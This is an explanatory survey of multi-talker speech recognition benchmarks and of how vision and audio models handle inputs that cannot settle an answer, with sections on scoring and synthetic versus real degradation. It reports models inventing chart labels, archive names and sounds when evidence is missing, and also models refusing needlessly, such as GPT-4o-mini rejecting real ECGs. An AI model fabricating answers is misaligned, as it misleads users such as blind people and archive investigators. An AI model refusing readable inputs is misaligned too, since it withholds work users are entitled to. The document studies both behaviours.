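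In real conversations, people interrupt and say "mm-hmm" while somebody else is talking. AMI, a collection of office meetings from 2005, is still in wide use. According to Cornell and colleagues, the best systems still get more than about 20% of its words wrong or assign them to the wrong person, unless somebody tells them who speaks when. The CHiME-8 challenge of 2024 used four newer sets:

| Recordings | Setting | People | Microphones | Share of time with overlap |
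|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixer 6 | Interviews | 2 | 10 | 13.9% |
| DiPCo | Dinner parties in one room | 4 | 35 | 24.9% |
| CHiME-6 | Dinner parties across several rooms | 4 | 24 | 26.7% |
| NOTSOFAR-1 | Office meetings | 4 to 8 | 7 | 29.6% |

The overlap figures are for the recordings used in the final scoring. Overlap can vary a lot within one setting. The two CHiME-6 dinner parties set aside for development have 43.5% overlap, compared with 26.7% for the two used in the final scoring.

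### Scoring when the order of speakers is arbitrary

A recogniser that has never met Anna and Ben can only call them "speaker 1" and "speaker 2", and it would be unfair to mark it down for picking the other order. The usual solution is the concatenated minimum-permutation word error rate (cpWER). The scoring program joins all the utterances of each speaker into one long text, tries every way of pairing the recogniser's speakers with the real ones, and keeps the pairing with the fewest errors:

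cpWER = fewest total word errors under any pairing ÷ total words spoken

Suppose Anna says "shall we meet on Thursday" and "at ten in the library", while Ben says "that is fine for me" and "but I will be late". Each speaks ten words, and the recogniser gets all twenty right.

In the first case, it labels Anna's words "speaker 2" and Ben's "speaker 1". Pairing speaker 1 with Anna gives 20 errors, because the two texts have no words in common. Pairing speaker 1 with Ben gives none, so the cpWER is 0%.

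In the second case, the system puts "but I will be late" under Anna's label. Every word under the wrong name counts twice, so with the best pairing, Anna's text has five extra words and Ben's lacks five. That makes ten errors in twenty words, or a cpWER of 50%, although the recogniser did not mishear anything.

| The recogniser's mistake | WER that ignores who spoke | cpWER | WER with fixed identities |
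|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the two labels throughout | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Puts one of Ben's sentences under Anna | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The last column applies when the system has information identifying each person in advance, such as a picture of each face. The first column is enough for a tester who only wants searchable text, but not for a doctor's office that records who reported which symptom.

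A newer version, the time-constrained cpWER (tcpWER), also requires the timestamps to be roughly right. In CHiME-8, a word counted as correct only if it was within five seconds of its true position. The score also depends on the rules for "um" and similar sounds. When Tawara and colleagues rescored the same transcripts from the best CHiME-8 systems with the previous round's stricter rules, tcpWER rose by 17 to 56%, depending on the recordings.

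### Errors by overlap ratio

LibriCSS gives the clearest picture of how errors grow with overlap, although its recogniser is now old. These are the word error rates when Chen and colleagues cut out each sentence at its true start and end:

| Overlap ratio | No separation | Separation with 1 microphone | Separation with 7 microphones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.7% | 12.1% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 18.8% | 17.6% | 11.6% |
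| 20% | 27.2% | 23.2% | 15.8% |
| 30% | 35.6% | 30.5% | 18.7% |
| 40% | 43.3% | 35.6% | 21.7% |

Without separation, each additional 10 percentage points of overlap added about 8 points of WER. The original audiobook files gave a WER of about 5%, so recording in the room more than doubled the errors even without overlap.

With one microphone, the program splits the recording into pieces, each covering a short moment and a narrow frequency band, and estimates how much of each piece belongs to each voice. This works because two voices are often strong in different pieces. With seven microphones, the program can also use the direction each voice comes from. *Elevating Robust Multi-Talker ASR by Decoupling Speaker Separation and Speech Recognition* (2025), which still tests on LibriCSS, gives the radius of the microphone circle as 4.25 cm. Sound takes up to a quarter of a millisecond to cross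 the circle, or about four samples at the usual rate of 16,000 per second. The program can use these delays to combine the seven signals so that the voice from one direction stays unchanged and everything else becomes as weak as possible.

The figures with separation are somewhat optimistic because the program produces two outputs for each sentence, and Chen and colleagues scored whichever had fewer errors. A real system would have to choose between them without the correct answer to check against.

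They also tested longer stretches of 60 to 120 seconds, scored without regard to who spoke. At 10% overlap, separation with one microphone lowered WER only from 21.7% to 20.9%. With no overlap and long pauses, it raised WER from 11.5% to 16.3%. Quick turn-taking also caused errors, even when nobody overlapped. WER without separation rose from 11.5% to 15.4% when the pauses shrank from about 3 seconds to half a second or less.

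### What the CHiME systems are given

The results of tests with several voices are comparable only if the systems had the same help:

| Test | Microphones | Information about the speakers |
|---|---|---|
| LibriCSS, single sentences | 1 or 7 | When each sentence starts and ends |
| CHiME-7 and CHiME-8, main tracks | 7 to 35 | None |
| CHiME-7, optional track | 10 to 35 | When each person speaks |
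| CHiME-9 MCoRec | 1, plus a 360° camera | Where each person's face is |
| CHiME-9 ECHI | Several, in glasses and hearing aids | A sample of each person's voice |
| Tawara and colleagues, single-microphone tests | 1 | None |

Only the last row resembles a phone lying on the table.

Cornell and colleagues report that in CHiME-7 and CHiME-8, the best systems had a tcpWER of around 11% on the NOTSOFAR-1 office meetings but more than 30% on the CHiME-6 dinner parties. The dinner parties had slightly less overlap, so the overlap ratio alone does not determine how hard a recording is. People at the dinner parties moved between rooms, cooked, and talked very informally.

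Much of the difficulty is in diarization, which means working out how many people are present and when each one speaks. All the CHiME-7 and CHiME-8 main-track systems used this information to separate the voices, so a mistake in counting affected every later step. One team's CHiME-7 system performed best on the four-person dinner parties but found too many speakers in the two-person interviews. When the organisers supplied the true speaking times, errors on CHiME-6 fell noticeably, but the best systems improved much less on the other two sets.

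Knowing the microphone layout also helps. *Microphone Array Geometry Independent Multi-Talker Distant ASR* (2025) describes a CHiME-8 system for any arrangement of microphones. On NOTSOFAR-1, it was five points behind the best system designed only for those meetings, which was built with knowledge of the exact layout. The developers of the general system later reduced the gap to two points.

Transcripts with a high tcpWER can still be good enough for some uses. Cornell and colleagues had language models summarise the NOTSOFAR-1 meetings from the transcripts, and some systems with a tcpWER above 50% led to summaries about as good as those from the best systems. A summary can still be accurate when many words are wrong if the topic comes up repeatedly, but a single phone number has to be transcribed correctly to be useful.

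The latest round, CHiME-9, includes a harder task called MCoRec. For *A Cocktail-Party Benchmark*, Nguyen, Zmolikova and colleagues (2025) recorded up to eight people around a table holding up to four separate conversations. Systems must transcribe each person's speech and work out who is talking with whom. The organisers' best system, which also used lip movements, had a WER of 49.9% on the development recordings. Klement and colleagues reached 33.7% and came second on the evaluation recordings, 0.16 points behind the winner. For comparison, the best recognisers that use both sound and lip movements have a WER of about 1% on a standard set of prepared talks.

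Nguyen and colleagues also report that systems without video had a WER above 100%, which they take as evidence of how important video is. Video does matter, but a WER that high doesn't necessarily mean that a system misrecognized any words. The task identifies people by their faces, so a system with only audio can't determine whose words to transcribe. If four people say 100 words each and the system attributes all 400 words to each of them, its WER is 300% even if it recognized every word correctly. The paper gives no details of these runs that would show how many of the errors were of this kind.

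The reference transcripts contain some mistakes too. Klement and colleagues found that two people in the development set were paired with somebody else's transcript, so even a perfect system would not score 0% error.

### Audio language models and simultaneous talkers

Tawara and colleagues compared three systems based on language models with two more traditional ones. Gemini 3.0 Flash is a general model from Google that they simply asked for a transcript with speakers and times. VibeVoice and Voxtral Mini Transcribe v2 are language models that their developers adapted for transcription. DiCoW first works out who speaks when and then has a modified Whisper transcribe each person in turn. The NTT system also separates the voices, using several microphones. These are the cpWERs:

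| System | Microphones | Mixer 6 | NOTSOFAR-1 | DiPCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCoW | 1 | 14.5% | 23.2% | 34.0% |
| VibeVoice | 1 | 16.0% | 35.8% | 68.8% |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe v2 | 1 | 19.4% | 54.4% | no score |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 1 | 58.3% | 39.1% | 91.2% |
| NTT | several | 15.0% | 14.5% | 23.6% |

VibeVoice was nearly as good as DiCoW with two speakers, but made twice as many errors with four people at dinner. Voxtral has no score on DiPCo because its output for some recordings listed more than 50 speakers.

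Gemini's tcpWER on NOTSOFAR-1 was 126.3%, while its cpWER was 39.1%. The measures differ only in that tcpWER limits how far off a word's timing can be, so most of the additional errors must come from wrong timestamps. Gemini is therefore about as good as VibeVoice for producing a readable record of an office meeting, but its timestamps are too inaccurate for a reader to click on a sentence and hear it.

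Overlapping speech explains at most about 63% of VibeVoice's errors on NOTSOFAR-1. Its tcpWER was 44.3% on overlapping utterances and 13.5% on the others, so its total would have fallen from 36.6% to 13.5% if the overlapping ones had been as easy as the rest. Tawara and colleagues conclude that overlap is the main source of errors because overlapping utterances account for about 90% of them, but those utterances also contain 75% of the words. Even at 63%, overlap is the largest single cause, but the share could be lower. An utterance counts as overlapping even if most of it is not, and overlapping utterances may be harder for other reasons, such as coming from larger and livelier meetings.

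When two people talked at once, VibeVoice often transcribed the dominant voice and left out the other, especially short remarks such as "yeah". *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) reports the same fault in a commercial-style recogniser tested on real overlapping speech from AMI. It recovered only about 18% of the words of whichever speaker it treated as second. Such a transcript can look fluent enough that a reader would not notice half of the conversation is missing.

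Combining the output with that of a second recogniser lowered WER on overlapping speech from 53.35% to 37.87%. The developers decided against using the combination, partly because the second recogniser had been trained on AMI and partly because only about 3.2% of their meeting audio overlaps. They estimate that it would reduce the errors in a whole meeting by less than 1%. Their estimate seems to assume that errors are as common in overlapping speech as elsewhere. If the WER outside the overlaps were 20%, the reduction would still be only a little over 2%.

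These models can also be tested with questions instead of transcripts. *Benchmarking Humans and Machines on Complex Multilingual Speech Understanding Tasks* (2025) mixed two voices into one channel and asked multiple-choice questions about what they had said. It compared models including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Audio Flamingo 3 with 40 people. Most models did well on a single clean voice, but the larger ones did significantly better than the smaller ones on the mixtures. Such questions can specify the speaker, so there is no doubt about whose words count. But a model can answer correctly after catching only a few words, so a good score would not show that it could take the minutes of a meeting.

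## What do models do when the input cannot settle the answer?

Most current models answer even when the input cannot settle the question. Asked about a chart label that is blurred beyond recovery, they usually name a specific label, often without mentioning the blur. Any such answer is a guess, so the right response is to abstain, which means declining to answer or asking for a better input. A specific answer is defensible when the input is ambiguous but still readable. For example, if a tiny picture could show either a cat or a dog, both answers are reasonable, and a test that accepts only one of them will misjudge some models.

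### When people disagree about the answer

CIFAR-10 is a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs sorted into ten categories such as cat, dog and truck. Some are hard to make out at this size, but the test set has only one label for each. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues asked 2,571 people to sort the 10,000 test pictures and collected 511,400 judgements, about 51 per picture. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, records the share of people who chose each category for each picture.

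A tester can compare these shares with a model's probabilities by calculating the cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = −(sum over categories c of h(c) × ln m(c))

Here h(c) is the share of people who chose category c, and m(c) is the probability the model gives it. Lower values are better, and the minimum occurs when the model's probabilities equal the human shares. When an input has a single stored label, h is 1 for that label and 0 for every other category.

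Suppose 60% of people see a cat in a picture, 40% see a dog, and the stored label is "cat".

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of cat | 90% | 48% |
| Probability of dog | 2% | 50% |
| Probability of truck | 8% | 2% |
| Top answer compared with the stored label | right | wrong |
| Cross-entropy with the stored label | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Cross-entropy with the human answers | 1.63 | 0.72 |

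Model A scores better against the stored label. But it gives "truck" four times the probability of "dog", although two in five people saw a dog and nobody saw a truck. Model B's probabilities are close to the human shares, and its cross-entropy is close to the best possible value of 0.67.

Giving each ambiguous input a single label limits the accuracy a model can reach. If a test has 1,000 pictures, 600 of cats and 400 of dogs, and nothing in the pixels tells them apart, no model can have an expected accuracy above 60%. A tester who doesn't know this might spend a long time looking for a fault that the model doesn't have.

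Human answers can improve training too. Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of image classifier on the share of people who chose each label, instead of on single labels. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 pictures, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a harder set. The harder set counted zebras as horses, for example. The classifiers also became much less confident when they were wrong, but only slightly less confident when they were right.

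However, people can disagree for reasons other than ambiguity, such as careless clicking. A model may also pick up details that people miss, in which case cross-entropy penalises it for being rightly sure. With 51 judgements, a share of 60% has a standard error of about 7 points, so the comparison is more reliable over many pictures than for any single one.

### Confidence and abstention

When the evidence is missing, a model needs some way to tell that it is likely to be wrong. Its confidence can serve this purpose if it is well calibrated, which means that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. To measure the calibration error, a tester sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

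calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Suppose a model gives 600 answers with an average confidence of 95% and gets 93% of them right. It gives another 400 with an average confidence of 90% and gets 60% right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 30 = 13.2 points, and 12 of those points come from the second group.

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues found that older classifiers became less well calibrated as the inputs moved further from the training data. Sui and colleagues found a similar problem in all 13 vision-language models they tested on Bench-C. Corruption increased the average distance between confidence and result, although some of that increase follows from lower accuracy alone.

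A model's confidence is useful for deciding when to abstain only if its wrong answers have lower confidence than its right ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that is 84% confident in every answer and right 84% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to withhold. A tester can check whether confidence is informative by withholding the least confident answers first and plotting the error rate among the remaining answers against the share of inputs still answered. If it is, the error rate falls as more answers are withheld, and otherwise the curve is flat.

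The following invented example compares two models on 1,000 photographs of medicine labels. People can read 800 of the labels, and the other 200 are too blurred for anyone to read.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 840 | 762 |
| Wrong answers | 160 | 28 |
| Abstentions on readable labels | 0 | 20 |
| Abstentions on unreadable labels | 0 | 190 |
| Accuracy over all photographs | 84% | 76.2% |
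| Answer rate | 100% | 79% |
| Errors among the answers given | 16% | 3.5% |

Model A is more accurate than model B but much less safe. Suppose model A got 60 of the unreadable labels right by naming common medicines, while model B got only 2 right. Lucky guesses would then account for 58 of the 78 correct answers by which model A leads. Withholding model A's least confident answers might not make it safe. If its confidence were unrelated to whether its answers were right, cutting its answer rate to 79% would still leave about 126 errors in 790 answers.

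### Permission to answer "unknown"

The simplest way to get a model to abstain is to say in the prompt that it may. Wang and Nalisnick (2025) tested this in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* with GPT-4o-mini and five open models. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, added noise, blur or other corruptions at several strengths, and asked the models to sort them into the CIFAR-10 categories. They then repeated the test with an added prompt sentence telling the model to answer "unknown" if it found an image ambiguous and couldn't classify it confidently.

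When the prompt did not include a sentence saying they could decline to answer, the models became less accurate as the noise grew. Llama 3.2 11B called one very noisy cat a dog, and another model called it a person, which was not one of the ten options. Some of the larger models still declined the worst images. With the sentence included, the models declined more images as the noise grew, and their accuracy on the images they did answer was much higher. Wang and Nalisnick conclude that the models could already detect the uncertainty but needed a prompt to act on it.

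A model can raise its accuracy on the remaining images by declining all but the easiest ones. To check for this, Wang and Nalisnick ran a second experiment in which they mixed 1,800 clean photographs from the ten categories with 1,200 that didn't belong to any of them, and asked the models to reject the latter. GPT-4o-mini rejected 97.4% of the photographs it should have rejected (its recall), and 96.4% of its rejections were correct (its precision), so on natural photographs it wasn't simply declining everything.

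The results were very different for electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The models had to label 1,000 real ECGs as normal or abnormal and reject 500 drawings of random lines. GPT-4o-mini rejected every drawing, but its precision was only 36.0%, meaning that only 36.0% of the images it rejected were drawings. It must therefore have also rejected about 889 of the 1,000 real ECGs. Qwen 2 7B, which is older and smaller than some of the other models, had a precision of 99.8% and a recall of 99.4%.

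GPT-4o-mini's behaviour, which Wang and Nalisnick call over-rejection, might be the better of the two. The prompt also allowed "unknown" for signals that the model couldn't classify as normal or abnormal. If GPT-4o-mini can't read ECGs, it was right to decline them, and Qwen's answers show only that it can distinguish an ECG from a scribble. To judge whether GPT-4o-mini declined too often, a tester would need to know how often each model's diagnoses were correct.

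The extra sentence hardly helped with galaxies. Wang and Nalisnick tested models on 5,000 telescope images from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify galaxies by shape. The models were less accurate on images that the volunteers disagreed about more. This is partly inevitable, because a single label is a poor standard when volunteers are split. It is more worrying that the models did not make effective use of the option to decline.

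To find out why, Wang and Nalisnick had the models describe each image 20 times, with some randomness in the wording, and measured how much the descriptions differed in meaning. Noisy photographs produced more varied descriptions than clean ones, and the images the models declined had the most varied descriptions. For galaxies, the variety stayed the same however much the volunteers disagreed, probably because the models don't know enough about galaxies to notice when one is ambiguous. A developer can use the same check on unlabelled images before relying on a model to abstain, although similar descriptions can also mean that the images are clear.

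The models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. The journal version, *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* (Wang and Nalisnick, 2026), reaches the same conclusions about natural and specialist images.

### Invented labels in charts

Some newer models still rarely report that they can't read something. Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) present SciFigBench, a test built on 250 charts from scientific papers, in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* In 228 of the charts, they completely blurred one label after people had confirmed that nothing else in the chart revealed it. They asked the models a question that depended on the label, such as which name appears second in the legend, without mentioning the blur.

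| Model | Admits that something is unreadable | Score for describing the original charts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 90.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19% | 81.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 15% | 80.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8% | 91.6 |

GPT-5.2 gave a specific answer in 96% of cases. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a response can include both a statement that the label is blurred and a guess at the label. In one chart, the blurred label was "Academic Funding", and GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", a category that wasn't in the chart. Across the eight models, only 5 to 14% of such guesses were right.

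GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro describe clear charts almost equally well, so a buyer couldn't have predicted this difference from their scores on those charts. (One caption in the paper gives Gemini's rate as 90% rather than 71%, which would widen the gap.) The form of the question also matters. When Oamen and colleagues asked for a general description of the chart, GPT-5.2 acknowledged the unreadable label in 23% of cases. The researchers suspect that training models to be helpful pushes them to answer direct questions, but they didn't test this. They also didn't tell the models that they could decline to answer, so adding a sentence like the one Wang and Nalisnick used might raise GPT-5.2's rate.

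A model that declined every question about a blurred label would get a perfect score on this part of the test. Oamen and colleagues therefore also included 215 charts where the right response was to infer the blurred label, such as a missing number on an axis with regular intervals. Gemini was more cautious than GPT-5.2, but the answers it did give were more often correct (66% compared with 59%).

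### Invented words in damaged documents

Transcribing a damaged page is harder than answering one question about it, because the model has to read most of the page and abstain only on certain words. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested open models on 175 pages from the archives of the Uruguayan dictatorship, scanned from poor microfilm. If a model accepted free-form instructions, they told it not to invent missing text and to mark unreadable passages as illegible.

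Most of the vision-language models compared produced plausible words for one region that contained nothing readable, and the words differed between models. This suggests that the words came from language patterns the models had learned rather than from faint traces on the page. Some models also added names to lists of people, even where the text was clear. An invented name could do real harm in an archive used to investigate human rights abuses.

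The usual score, the character error rate (CER), hides such errors. It works like the word error rate but counts characters. In its reasoning mode, Qwen 3.6 had a median CER of 1.72%, compared with 5.74% for DocTR, the best traditional text-recognition program by this measure. But replacing an eight-letter surname on a page of 2,000 characters adds at most 0.4 percentage points to the page's CER. An invented surname is also harder to notice than a traditional program's mistake of turning an "e" into a "c", because the surname looks right. Gardella and colleagues give examples of these failures but don't count them, so it isn't clear how common they are.

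A tester can separate reading from guessing by changing the text so that a guess gives the wrong answer. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) altered individual characters in printed Ancient Greek and Arabic texts. The output of all five vision-language models then differed more from the printed text than the output of either traditional program. A tester could do the same with receipts by printing an unusual price or misspelling a common product.

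*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores abstention character by character on damaged identity cards, receipts and prescriptions. A model should copy clear characters, include damaged ones that a person could still recognise, and leave blanks for unrecognisable ones. If the "t" and "i" in "Beautiful" are covered, it should leave a gap there, even though anyone can guess the word. This would be needlessly strict for a shopping list, but it makes sense for an identity number, where the neighbouring digits don't reveal the missing one.

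They also trained a small Qwen model with rewards for following these rules. It averaged 58.1%, compared with 30.2% for GPT-4o, without losing much on ordinary text-reading tests. The comparison favours the trained model because its training used the required format and similar material. Two different Qwen models have identical results in every column of the paper's table, probably because of a copying error, so the other models' scores need checking too.

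### Photographs taken by blind users

VizWiz is the best-known collection of real questions about photographs that may not contain the answer. Blind people took the photographs and asked the questions. According to *VIAssist* (2024), it contains 31,000 photographs, each with ten answers from online workers, and 28% are marked "unanswerable". Some are blurred or completely dark, and in others the object is missing or only partly in the frame.

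If 28% of the questions have no answer, a model that never abstains gets at least 28% wrong. Always replying "unanswerable" would get 28% right without looking at the pictures. *VIAssist* reports that two older models identified the unanswerable questions accurately, but a model can also do this by declining too often, so the result means little without the share of answerable questions that the same models declined.

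*Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024) tested six vision-language models that write longer answers and found that they often invented answers to unanswerable questions. Blind and low-vision people also rated the answers, and their ratings of correctness did not match how correct the answers were, unsurprisingly, since they couldn't compare the answers with the picture. A sighted user can see that a photo is blurred and distrust the answer, but a blind user who asks for the expiry date on a milk carton can't tell an invented date from a real one. A request to turn the carton around is far more useful to them than a guess.

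### Invented speech and sounds

Speech recognisers can invent text too. The 2024 paper *Careless Whisper* documented passages in Whisper's transcripts that nobody had spoken. The clearest way to test for this is to give the model recordings without speech, such as traffic or an empty room, for which the correct transcript is blank. Word error rate is undefined for these recordings because it divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero. A tester can instead report how many of the recordings produced any text and how many words the model invented per minute of audio.

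*MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) tests models that answer questions about sound, using 12,000 questions about 3,000 clips of music, speech and everyday sounds. Many questions contain a false assumption, such as asking how many times a cat meows in a recording of a doorbell. Others ask for something the clip can't reveal, such as who recorded the sound of breaking glass and with which microphone. A good answer corrects the assumption or says that the clip doesn't contain the information.

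All ten models that Soi and colleagues tested made unsupported claims in more than a third of their answers. The lowest rates were 36.1% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 36.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the highest was 74.8% for MiMo-Audio. Every model did worst on music and best on speech. The researchers designed the questions to mislead, so these rates don't measure how often the models make such claims in ordinary use. The clips are ordinary recordings that were not deliberately degraded, so the test measures whether a model detects missing evidence but not how it handles noise.

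MISHAP-Bench also shows how much the scoring rule matters. Soi and colleagues took answers from two earlier tests, which compare each answer with a stored one, and had people check them for unsupported claims. The reviewers found far fewer than the original scores implied, partly because the tests had counted honest statements of uncertainty as hallucinations. Under that rule, a model that expressed uncertainty could only have improved its score by guessing instead.

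MISHAP-Bench has the opposite weakness. It counts only unsupported claims, so a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. Qwen2.5-Omni declined about three quarters of the questions that required outside knowledge about speech and everyday sounds, which helps explain its low rate. Declining was often correct on these questions, but the rate alone doesn't show how many useful answers the model withheld.

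Soi and colleagues also tried to make the models rely more on the recording. In the most successful method, the model predicts each next word twice, with and without the audio. The program then lowers the scores of words that are likely even without it:

adjusted score = γ × score with audio − δ × score without audio

The weights γ and δ set how strong the correction is. The method lowered Kimi-Audio's rate of unsupported answers from 50.5% to 32.8%, but lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's only from 36.1% to 35.9%. The method also requires the model's internal scores, which closed models may not provide.

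### Scoring wrong answers and needless refusals

An ordinary accuracy score gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing never lowers the score. On a question with four options, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average. A developer who trains or selects models by accuracy will therefore favour those that always answer.

The remedy is to subtract c points for each wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns it an average of

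p − c × (1 − p)

This is more than zero, the score for abstaining, only if p is greater than c ÷ (1 + c). A tester who wants answers only when the model is at least 90% likely to be right should therefore set c to 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. For the two models that read medicine labels, the penalty changes the result as follows:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B | A model that always abstains |
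|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 840 | 762 | 0 |
| 1 | 680 | 734 | 0 |
| 9 | −600 | 510 | 0 |

With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, a model that always abstains scores higher than model A. That may be fair if a wrong answer could poison somebody, but such a model is useless. A tester can also subtract a point for each abstention on a readable label. Model B then loses 20 points and ends with 490, while the model that always abstains falls to −800. The second penalty also makes models less cautious, because on a label that is certainly readable, answering now has a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability of being right is above 80%, instead of 90%.

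A tester who wants to penalise needless refusals must first define them. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) uses two different rules. For VizWiz, it follows the dataset's labels, so a model should abstain when the photograph doesn't contain the answer. For Food-101, a set of pictures of dishes, a model should abstain when it can't recognise the dish. The paper counts a dish as unrecognised if the right answer isn't the model's first choice and ten separate attempts all fail. Under this second rule, a model can be right to abstain even when the photograph is sharp.

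The second rule suits a user who only wants to know when to trust a particular model. It would also settle the argument about the ECGs, because it counts a refusal as needless only if the model could have given the right diagnosis. But it is a poor basis for comparing models, because each model gets its own list of questions to decline, and a weak model's list is longer.

The right penalty depends on the use. A pharmacy might set it at 50, and someone sorting holiday photographs might set it at 0.5. With the lower penalty, model A scores higher, by 760 points to 748, if needless refusals aren't penalized. Testers should therefore publish the numbers of right answers, wrong answers, and abstentions on readable and unreadable inputs, so users can apply their own penalties.

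## Do artificial degradations predict results on real poor-quality inputs?

Artificial degradations can predict which models will do better on real inputs with the same kind of fault, but they predict less reliably how much accuracy a model will lose. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and speech recognisers that are several years old. Direct comparisons for vision-language models are rare.

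The advantages of artificial degradations are mainly practical. A tester who blurs 1,000 labeled photographs can compare each one with its sharp original, so any change in the score comes from the blur alone. The tester also knows how strong the blur is and doesn't have to pay for new labels. Someone has to find and label real blurred photographs, and a sharp version of the same moment almost never exists.

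Artificial degradations may not predict results on real poor-quality inputs because real faults arise differently. When someone with a shaky hand takes a photo in a dim kitchen, the phone amplifies the weak signal, smooths away some of the noise, corrects the colours and compresses the result. Each step acts on the output of the one before, and the processing varies between phones. A program that adds noise to a finished JPEG doesn't reproduce this sequence. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points out that test designers usually group corruptions to suit the test rather than by how images form. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) adds that researchers often don't know, or don't check, how likely their corruptions are in reality.

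An artificial test can also rank models correctly without accurately predicting how much their performance drops on real inputs. Suppose two models lose 10 and 20 points with artificial blur but only 3 and 6 points with real blur. The artificial test identifies the more robust model, but it overstates both losses by a factor of more than three.

### The 204-model study

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an early version of the ImageNet-C paper, claimed that better results on its 15 corruptions should indicate better general robustness. Taori and colleagues tested this with 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 settings. The classifiers included 78 with ordinary training, 86 whose developers had tried to make them more robust, and 30 trained on far more data.

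The artificial settings included 38 corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression. For comparison, Taori and colleagues used seven tests with unmodified images:

- Four consist of newly collected pictures, including ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied positions and surroundings.
- Two check whether a classifier stays right across nearly identical video frames.
- ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

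Taori and colleagues measured each classifier's effective robustness (its accuracy beyond what its clean score predicts) on artificial corruptions and on ImageNetV2, whose images are unmodified. Among classifiers with special or additional training, the correlation between the two was 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Comparisons with the other unmodified images led to similar conclusions. They conclude that robustness to artificial shifts often transfers little or not at all to natural ones.

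Results on some individual corruptions, such as brightness changes and Gaussian blur, correlated more strongly with results on newly collected pictures than the average over all corruptions did. But training on either one didn't make classifiers substantially more robust on those pictures.

Training on larger and more diverse data was the main exception. Three of the more accurate classifiers trained this way did 1.1 to 2.1 points better on ImageNetV2 than their clean scores predicted. But a network trained on 300 million images from Google did 0.2 points worse than predicted, so quantity alone was not enough. Taori and colleagues also trained classifiers on subsets of ImageNet, as small as 1/32 of the images, and found that less data lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness.

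All of these classifiers date from 2020 or earlier, before today's vision-language models. A bigger limitation is that none of the seven tests is a collection of degraded photographs. The study therefore shows that resistance to artificial noise and blur is a weak predictor of how well a classifier handles new, mostly clear photographs. It doesn't show whether results on artificial blur predict results on real blur. On ImageNetV2, clean accuracy already explains almost all of the differences between ordinary classifiers, so resistance to artificial degradation could add little to the prediction.

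### Artificial and real blur

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, made a more direct comparison. They searched Flickr for the names of ImageNet categories together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 blurred photographs from 100 categories. They then tested versions of ResNet-50 on these photographs and on the four artificial blurs in ImageNet-C. These are some of the error rates:

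| Training of ResNet-50 | Artificial blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65% | 58.7% |
| On about ten times as many labeled images first | 59% | 54.8% |
| With AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| With DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| With AugMix and DeepAugment | 45% | 51.7% |
| To resist adversarial inputs | 74% | 71.6% |

AugMix alters training images by applying random combinations of simple changes, such as shifting the image or reducing the number of tones. DeepAugment passes each training image through a neural network that the researchers have deliberately disrupted, which produces odd textures and colours.

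The paper's nine versions of ResNet-50 rank in almost the same order on artificial and real blur, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. Hendrycks and colleagues call such results a "resounding validation" of artificial tests. That description is fair for choosing between these versions, although 1,000 photographs are too few to separate AugMix from DeepAugment.

AugMix and DeepAugment together lowered the error rate by 20 percentage points on artificial blur but by only 7 on real blur, so a developer who relied on the artificial test would have expected almost three times the actual benefit. Readers can't tell from the two columns whether real blur is milder than artificial blur, because the real photographs cover fewer categories and have no sharp versions for comparison.

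(The paper also lists a tenth model, ResNet-152, with an average error of 58% on artificial blur. Its four separate figures average 72%. They are identical to its errors relative to AlexNet in another table, so somebody probably copied the wrong row.)

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested classifiers on pictures of shops from Google Street View. A ResNet-50 trained on North American pictures had an error rate of 27.2% in North America and 56.7% in France. With DeepAugment, which alters the training images, the error rate in France was 59.1%. Altered training images can help a classifier with blur without helping it recognise unfamiliar shopfronts. This largely removes the conflict with Taori and colleagues, because most of their natural tests resemble the change of country more than the change in sharpness.

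### Choosing the corruptions

The selection of corruptions also affects how well a test predicts other results. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, started with 40 corruptions and measured how much each pair overlaps, that is, how far training on one also helps with the other. Write "gain" for the increase in retention after training:

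overlap of A and B = ½ × ( gain on B from training on A ÷ gain on B from training on B + gain on A from training on B ÷ gain on A from training on A )

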